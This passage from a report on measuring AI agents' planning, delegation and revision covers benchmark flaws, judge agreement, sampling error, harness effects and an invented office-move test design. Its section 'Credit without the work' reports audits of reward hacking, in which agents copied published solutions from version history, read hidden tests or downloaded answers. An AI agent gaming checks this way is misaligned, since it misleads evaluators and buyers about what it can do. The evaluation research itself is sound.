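| Planning | 35.2% | Stuck on a failed plan (20 runs), part of the instruction ignored (18) |
| Execution | 13.9% | Wrong place or control on the screen (9) |
| Verification and feedback | 39.3% | Repeating an action that had no effect (36) |
| Other or unclear | 11.5% | |

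Planning failures and feedback failures are hard to tell apart. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent cannot think of an alternative, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but does not notice that nothing happened. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same, and a reviewer has to infer which kind of failure this was. The two models agreed only moderately on these categories, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The counts of 48 verification errors and 43 planning errors therefore don't reliably show that verification errors were more common.

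### Credit without the work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task can be completed only with the ability under test, whether the checker accepts only completed tasks, and whether the developers report the benchmark's weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their checkers, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

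In tau-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The checker counts an unchanged database as success, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. A test of revision should reward agents for leaving correct work alone, so it could have the same flaw. Testers can check for this by reporting the score of an agent that does nothing.

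Errors also made some scores too low. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

The checklist mostly treats such flaws as ones a careful developer can fix before release. Agents have since become much better at finding the flaws that remain. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. They required evidence that the agent had done so knowingly.

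In a comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked 24% of the tasks it passed, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 68%, and Claude Fable 5 hacked 73%. The rates then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The most common method was to copy the published solution from the project's version history, which was still in the sandbox. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better model behavior, because the runs may have differed in their access to the history and the internet.

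Hacking can also make an improved model look worse than its predecessor. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had hacked 12 of the 13.

Removing one shortcut may leave another. In one task, a repair blocked access to the version history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere in the sandbox, and one of seven new runs read it. In a robot-modelling task from Agents' Last Exam, three models had downloaded an existing description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues blocked the internet, only one of nine new attempts passed. Benchmark maintainers therefore need to rerun agents after each repair and can't rely only on a checklist completed before release.

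In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 20 software projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times per task, for 1,300 runs in total, and reported reward hacking in 13.8% of them. This figure counts attempts, such as probing the checker or reading a solution file. Agents submitted work containing a shortcut in 10.2% of runs, and none of those runs earned credit, so the 13.8% does not measure how much cheating raised scores.

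The models differed enormously. GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

The audit found no shortcut that earned credit, but it could detect only shortcuts that left a trace in the record or set off an alarm in the checker. A cleverer shortcut would have looked like legitimate work, so Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

### Completion, partial scores and weights

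Binary completion and partial scores can rank agents differently. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate was five percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, but its partial score was slightly lower. Completion is the better measure for an employer who wants work that needs no correction, though the partial score may matter more if a person will finish the job.

A partial score also depends on how much each requirement counts. Suppose the office move has ten requirements, including leaving the old office before the lease ends. Agent A meets the other nine but leaves late, while Agent B leaves on time but misses three minor requirements.

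| Weighting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten requirements count equally | 90% | 70% |
| Leaving on time counts ten times as much as each of the others | 47% | 84% |

Neither agent completed the task, and which one looks better depends only on the weights. The second weighting is probably closer to the client's view, but testers should publish the result for each requirement so that readers can apply their own weights.

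### How well do model judges agree with people?

To test its model judges, *OSWorld 2.0* collected three states from each of 20 tasks, mostly from partway through agents' runs, and had people label the checkpoints that a model would normally judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human labels 98.5% of the time. This is a good result, but the test did not cover the programs that decide the other 88% of the benchmark's score. The OSWorld audit found that such programs can be wrong too.

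High agreement can also be easy to achieve. If almost every run deserves the same verdict, two careless judges will usually agree. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two of the researchers in Luo and colleagues' audit separately labelled 39 passing runs as earned or unearned. They agreed on 87% of the runs, but chance alone would have produced agreement of about 83%, so kappa was only 0.25. The audit's model judges then matched the human labels on all 31 runs where the two researchers had agreed on a more detailed classification, but that test left out the eight runs the researchers found hardest to classify.

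*HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, avoided this problem by sampling 30 subtasks its judge had passed and 30 it had failed. People agreed with the judge in 93.3% of their reviews (95% interval 87.4% to 97.1%). All 60 subtasks came from runs by Claude Opus 4.6, so the judge might be more or less accurate on another agent's work.

Model judges can agree with each other and still disagree with an expert. *LH-Bench* (2026) had three models rate web pages that agents had built from design files. The average agreement between models (kappa) was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a model and 0.60 with four written by experts. But when a human expert compared pairs of the pages, the expert's agreement with the models on individual runs was close to chance (kappa 0.08). A judge that reliably detects whether a button exists may still be poor at judging the page's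 overall quality. Only one expert took part, though, so some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with a perfect checker, a score depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. If these are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error is

√(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 108) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

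The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 7.6 points either way, so the completion rate on the wider set of tasks could plausibly be from 13% to 28%. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 700 tasks and cost around $50,000 at this model's price per task.

Two agents can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. When the lead is small, its standard error is roughly √d ÷ n, where d is the number of tasks that only one agent completes and n is the total number of tasks. Suppose agent A completes 11 tasks that B does not, and B completes 9 that A does not. A then leads by two tasks, or 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Even if they differed on only ten tasks, the margin of error would be nearly six points. A lead of two or three points on a benchmark of this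 size is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

The same agent can also get different results on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses, running each configuration ten times on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied when randomness in the models' word choice was turned off.

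Those were fairly weak open models, and stronger ones may be steadier. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on 45 of the benchmark's hardest tasks, and it solved 36, 37 and 36. But the total can stay stable while the set of solved tasks changes. Across the models they reran, a typical rerun changed the outcome on 13% of these tasks.

A model's score on a single long task can vary greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, reports that one model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another, though both started from the same state.

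Repeating each task reduces this second kind of uncertainty and shows how dependable an agent is. It does little to reduce the first kind, because there are still only 108 tasks.

### How the harness changes a ranking

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro were only 4.9 points apart in one standard harness. On a different benchmark, changing the harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that differences in harness can easily determine how models rank.

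Liu and Han found much smaller effects when they compared three widely used coding harnesses and added the missing control, a rerun with nothing changed. Across seven models, no harness was consistently best, and switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. But OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue replies cut off by a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led one of them by 14 points on the hard tasks.

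The findings most likely differ because all three of these harnesses are mature products that suit the work. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% when minimally connected to a benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. Their tasks were also mainly software repairs, with some spreadsheet editing and data analysis. Memory and sub-agents may matter more on longer projects like those in HandsOffBench.

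Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well 22 benchmarks rank agents. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. For complete systems of model and harness it was 0.94 to 0.99, but for the underlying models it was only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding tasks can't fully close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise no higher than

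M ÷ (M + F ÷ h),

where M is the variance due to the models, F is the variance due to how well particular models fit particular harnesses, and h is the number of harnesses. If M and F are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one harness and 0.75 with three. Many of the benchmarks had data from only two or three harnesses, so the estimates of F are rough, but the advice is sound. Someone buying a complete agent can rely on its score far more than someone choosing a model to put in a harness of their own.

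### Limits, versions and leaked answers

The effect of a step limit depends on the harness. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks when it could make several tool calls per step and 13.9% when it could make only one. That difference could be chance, given the margins above, and the partial scores were nearly identical. But Opus 4.7 took an average of 161 steps with several calls per step and 318 with one, so a limit of 200 steps would have hurt it much more in the single-call setup. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing between 150 and 500 steps, so a low limit would probably have favoured it over Opus 4.7. Token budgets can change a ranking in the same way.

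Scores reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different tests. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports OSWorld 2.0 results on 82 of the 108 tasks, using the August release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used all 108 tasks from the June release, but gave its agent a command line that most of the original baselines lacked. It also used the same Qwen model as agent, judge and simulated user. Neither set of scores is directly comparable with the June results.

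Leaked answers help the agents that look for them. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. A leak can also come from the benchmark's own software. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of tau-bench's official agents loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test tasks.

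### Which problems grow with task length?

Long tasks are expensive to run, so benchmarks have fewer of them and sampling error tends to be larger. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and Desai and colleagues put the cost of running them all five times at tens of thousands of dollars. For an agent that succeeds in 30% of its 100 runs, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points if every run were independent. If the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, repeating the tasks would add no information and the margin would be about 20 points. The benchmark's published error bars assume independence, so they are probably too narrow for predicting results on other projects.

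Checker errors also distort binary scores more on long tasks. Suppose a checker has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each correctly met requirement, independently of the others. A flawless run would pass 76% of the time on a task with 27 requirements, the average in OSWorld 2.0, but only 14% of the time on one with 195, the average for a project in HandsOffBench. The partial score would fall by an average of one point in both cases, which is a good reason to report both measures.

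Differences between harnesses probably grow too, because the harness determines what an agent keeps from a long history. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

The evidence that longer runs lead to more reward hacking is weaker. Rates were higher on SWE-Bench Pro's shorter tasks than in SWE-Marathon, even though a long run gives an agent more time to look for a shortcut. The two audits used different counting methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that whether the agent can access a solution matters more than how long it runs.

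Time limits make it particularly hard to judge how well an agent plans. Timeouts made up 31.4% of the 526 SWE-Marathon failures that Desai and colleagues classified as the agent's fault. The agents had between two and ten hours per task but were not told the limit. Without this information, an agent can't decide which parts of a project to finish first, so some of those timeouts may reflect the missing information more than poor planning.

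## What would a test of all three abilities look like?

A test designer can avoid doubts like the one about SWE-Marathon's timeouts by deciding in advance which comparison will measure each ability. The example below uses the office move, which nobody has run as a test, and all of its scores are invented.

### The office move as a complete task

The task can be structured like those in *VibeLifeBench*, with scripted events and weighted checks. On day one, the client asks the agent to move 40 people before the lease ends on day ten, for at most $50,000. The agent has to find everything else in the records. These include a floor plan, two price lists (one out of date), a letter from the new landlord that forbids drilling into one wall, and a note on which decisions only the client can make. The internet provider's website mentions that the company needs a week's notice. The agent knows from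 the start that it has 500 steps. It gets a turn only when someone writes to it or a reminder it set comes due.

The cabling has to be in place before the desks arrive on day six, the technicians set up the computers on day seven, and the staff arrive on day nine. The main agent can delegate to two sub-agents. One is good at reading floor plans but unreliable with bookings, and the other is good with bookings but unreliable at reading floor plans. The main agent can look up their past results, and it may do everything itself.

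On day four, the furniture supplier moves the delivery to day eight and reports the change only on its tracking page. The technicians will reschedule for free until the end of day five, after which they charge $600.

On day six, the client writes that ten employees will work from home. The agent should tell those ten not to come in and reduce the technicians' job to 30 computers. It should leave the desk order alone, because the supplier doesn't accept returns. The client has reserved the choice between buying the ten employees laptops for $8,000 and sending them their office computers. The laptop quote expires at the end of day eight and the client takes a day to reply, so the agent has to ask by day seven.

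| When | What the checker reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| End of day one | Date of the internet booking, total spending committed, questions sent before the first order | Planning |
| When the cabling order goes out | Who prepared it, whether any brief mentioned the protected wall, whether the order covers 40 desks | Delegation |
| End of day five | Whether the agent opened the tracking page after the change, new dates for the technicians and movers | Noticing and revision |
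| End of day seven | Emails to staff, number of computers, unchanged desk order, a question about the laptops and no purchase without an answer | Revision and the reserved decision |
| End of day ten | Working places for 30 people, an empty old office, total spending, agreement between the schedule, bookings and emails | The whole project |

The checker has to record whether the agent noticed the delay before day six, because the client's message may send the agent back to the furniture order, where it would see the new date by chance. The checker should also save a copy of the schedule at each point, as Liu and colleagues do with submissions in DeliverBench, so that a later repair doesn't hide an earlier mistake.

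The last row matters because agents do worse on requirements that span several stages. In *VibeLifeBench*, Claude Opus 5 passed 44.9% of single-stage checks but 31.0% of checks that combined several stages.

The tester also has to confirm that the original schedule for the office move fails once the desks are late, and that a corrected schedule passes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to command-line tasks, keeping an altered environment only if the original solution failed in it and an adapted one succeeded.

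### Changing one thing at a time

A single run of this task shows roughly where an agent went wrong. To measure how much each weakness lowers the score, the tester needs variants that each differ from a baseline in one respect. In the baseline, the desks arrive on time, and the agent makes its own plan and delegates as it likes. Every variant of the whole project includes the client's day-six message.

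| Variant | What the tester changes | Invented score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 70 |
| Separate jobs | Each job starts from correct earlier results | 82 |
| Announced delay | The supplier emails the new date on day four | 60 |
| Silent delay | Only the tracking page changes | 35 |
| Supplied plan | The agent receives a correct order of jobs, with dates | 78 |
| Working alone | The agent has no sub-agents | 64 |
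| Supplied division | The agent is told which jobs to give to which sub-agent | 73 |

With these scores, the agent loses 12 points because the jobs form one project rather than separate tasks. HandsOffBench makes the same comparison with real projects. A better plan would add up to eight points. The agent scores six points higher when it delegates than when it works alone, and a better division of work would add three more.

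The announced and silent variants must be identical except in the channel through which the agent can learn of the delay. Kadu and colleagues explicitly specify this channel as one of four parts that define each change. The other three are what changes, what triggers it, and a guard that stops it from happening twice.

The supplied plan should not specify who does each job, because that would change planning and delegation together. Even an instruction to plan can alter how an agent delegates. When *MS-Eval* required DeepSeek-V4-Flash to consult a planning sub-agent first, the share of tasks in which it delegated unnecessarily rose from 9% to 61%. The division of work that the designers supply may not be the best one, a separate weakness that *MS-Eval*'s oracle condition exposed.

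Two further variants would catch agents that do well for the wrong reasons. Like *When Nothing Announces the Change*, one adds a harmless change, such as a different delivery van. The other plants an error in a sub-agent's report. This error needs a separate variant because an agent working alone never receives such a report and would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

### What the 10 and 25 points mean

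The agent scores 70 with no delay, 60 with an announced delay and 35 with a silent one. The simplest reading is that it loses 10 points when it has to revise its plan and another 25 when it also has to notice the delay itself. That reading depends on several assumptions.

One is that the delayed move is no harder in itself, but it leaves less slack, since the staff now arrive on the day the lease ends. The tester can measure the effect of this by setting the delivery for day eight from the start. If the agent then scored 66, the tighter schedule would account for four of the 10 points and revising for six.

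Another is that the email gives the agent only the news. But it also gives the agent a turn on day four, so the other variants need an unrelated email at the same time. The timing of the news matters too. Singh and colleagues found that seven models averaged 84.1% on one set of unaltered tasks and 53.4% on the altered versions, and that disclosing the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the loss. The invented scores give almost the same proportion, 25 points out of 35. But Singh and colleagues disclosed the change in the instructions, before the agent had made any plans, so their figure includes the advantage of never having to revise, which an email on day four would not provide.

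The reading also assumes that an agent seeing the new date does as well as one receiving the email, which is doubtful. In the same experiments, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%.

The record of page visits can help here. Suppose the agent opened the tracking page in time in 70% of the silent runs, and that an agent that never learns of the delay scores 20. If seeing the page were as good as getting the email, the average would be

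0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48.

The actual score is 35, so only 12 of the 25 points come from the agent failing to look. The other 13 come from runs in which it had the new date but did not use it properly.

Both losses also depend on how the tester weights the checks. If the tester doubled the weight of every check affected by the delivery date, both losses would grow even if the agent behaved the same way.

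Scores also vary by chance. For the two best models in *VibeLifeBench*, scores on the same task typically varied by about 10 points (one standard deviation) from run to run. At three runs per variant, the margin of error on a difference would be about 16 points, which is small enough to detect the 25-point loss but not the 10-point loss. Bringing the margin down to 10 points would take about eight runs per variant. For coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling similar agents apart takes roughly 39 to 113.

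Running each variant only once is especially risky when agents sometimes fail to finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and agent set-up finished in some runs but not others.

### What it would cost

Combining every option (two settings for the jobs, three for the delay, two for the plan and three for delegation) would give 36 versions of each task. As a rough guide to the expense, running Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task.

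| Design, 108 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One version, one run | $7,800 | $2,800 |
| Seven variants, one run each | $54,000 | $19,000 |
| Seven variants, three runs each | $163,000 | $58,000 |
| All 36 combinations, one run each | $280,000 | $99,000 |
| All 36 combinations, three runs each | $840,000 | $297,000 |

These are estimates for one model at June 2026 prices. The office move could be cheaper because the agent can use email and booking tools directly instead of working from screenshots. Sub-agents usually raise the cost, by between $0.10 and $4.20 per task for most models in *MS-Eval*. The table also leaves out the work of building the tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, just the two human trials of each task, at 1.6 hours each, come to about 350 hours.

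In published experiments, adding variants quickly increases the number of runs. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which tests coding agents that take over interrupted work, began with 75 software tasks. These tasks produced 181 points at which a second agent could take over, and testing four versions of each point took 724 runs per model.

When variants of a test begin identically, testers can save money by running the shared part once. The three delay variants are identical until day four, so the tester can save everything at the end of day three and continue from there three times. If the first three days account for 40% of a run's cost, the three variants cost as much as 2.2 full runs instead of three. The comparison is also fairer, because all three continue from the same plan. The tester still needs several different starting runs, since one unusually good or bad plan would affect all three results.

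### Which variants to keep

A tester with a limited budget should drop the 36 combinations first. They would reveal interactions, such as whether a supplied plan makes an agent less likely to check for changes, but the seven variants are enough to answer the main questions. Of those seven, the supplied division is the easiest to give up, because its result is hard to interpret unless the tester has shown that the division is good. The separate jobs can be dropped next, because they show that an agent loses something in a long project but not which ability is responsible.

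That leaves the baseline, the announced delay, the silent delay, the supplied plan and working alone. If five are still too many, the silent delay should be the last one cut, because its records contain some evidence about all three abilities: the internet booking on day one, the brief for the cabling, and the visit to the tracking page with the corrections that followed.

A company that only wants to choose an agent can spend much less by using successive halving. It tries all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the weaker half, and tests the rest on more. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that this method met its selection target on SWE-bench for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. But the first round has to include altered tasks, because otherwise it could eliminate the better choice. On Singh and colleagues' unaltered tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 94.5% and Kimi 2.6 scored 92.7%.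 On the altered ones, GPT-5.4 mini fell to 61.9% and Kimi 2.6 fell to 74.7%.

### How many tasks and domains?

However often an agent repeats the office move, the results describe only office moves. A formula that separates variation between tasks from variation between runs, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) does, can show how to divide the budget. For the average difference between two variants,

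standard error = √((B² + W² ÷ k) ÷ n),

where n is the number of tasks, k is the number of runs per variant, B is how much the true difference varies between tasks, and W is how much a measured difference varies between runs. If a single score varies by 10 points between runs, W is about 14. Suppose B is 20. With 108 runs per variant, 36 tasks run three times give a margin of error of about seven points, while 108 tasks run once give less than five. For a general claim, new tasks are therefore a better use of money than repeats, provided that someone has already built them.

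The tasks should also come from different domains. In *VibeLifeBench*, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 5 by nine points on shopping but lost by 12 on renting a home, so a test of either domain alone would have given a misleading ranking. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

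The combined test could sensibly start with nine domains of 14 tasks each. Running five variants of the 126 tasks once would cost about $45,000 at $72 per run. On the assumptions above, the margin of error would be about four points overall but 13 within a single domain. The test could therefore detect a 10-point weakness in revision across office work as a whole, but not within a single domain such as accounting. Nine domains within one benchmark probably differ less from each other than nine separate benchmarks do, so the gain in reliability may be smaller than in Hardy and colleagues' figures.

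No fixed number of tasks is enough for every purpose. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed past results to see how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which of two agents was better. It took 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. Huang advises testers to decide in advance how large a lead matters and which groups of tasks the sample must cover.

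The changes also need to vary, because a test with only late deliveries would show only that an agent checks deliveries. In ReScopeBench, Huang and colleagues vary the rules, the location of information, permissions, the available resources and the tools that can do a job, sometimes several at once. In the office move, the building manager might ban deliveries before noon, or the client might withdraw the agent's permission to pay invoices.

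A limited budget forces a trade-off between breadth, realism and control. Control should come first, because without it even a thousand realistic tasks would not separate the abilities. Breadth comes next if the tester wants to make a general claim. Realism can mostly wait, except for details that affect the agent's decisions, such as bookings that cost money to move or a client who takes a day to answer. The tester could repeat ten of the tasks on a full desktop and check whether the gap between results with announced and silent delays stays about the same. If it does not, the cheaper version is a poor guide to how the agent would perform in a real office.
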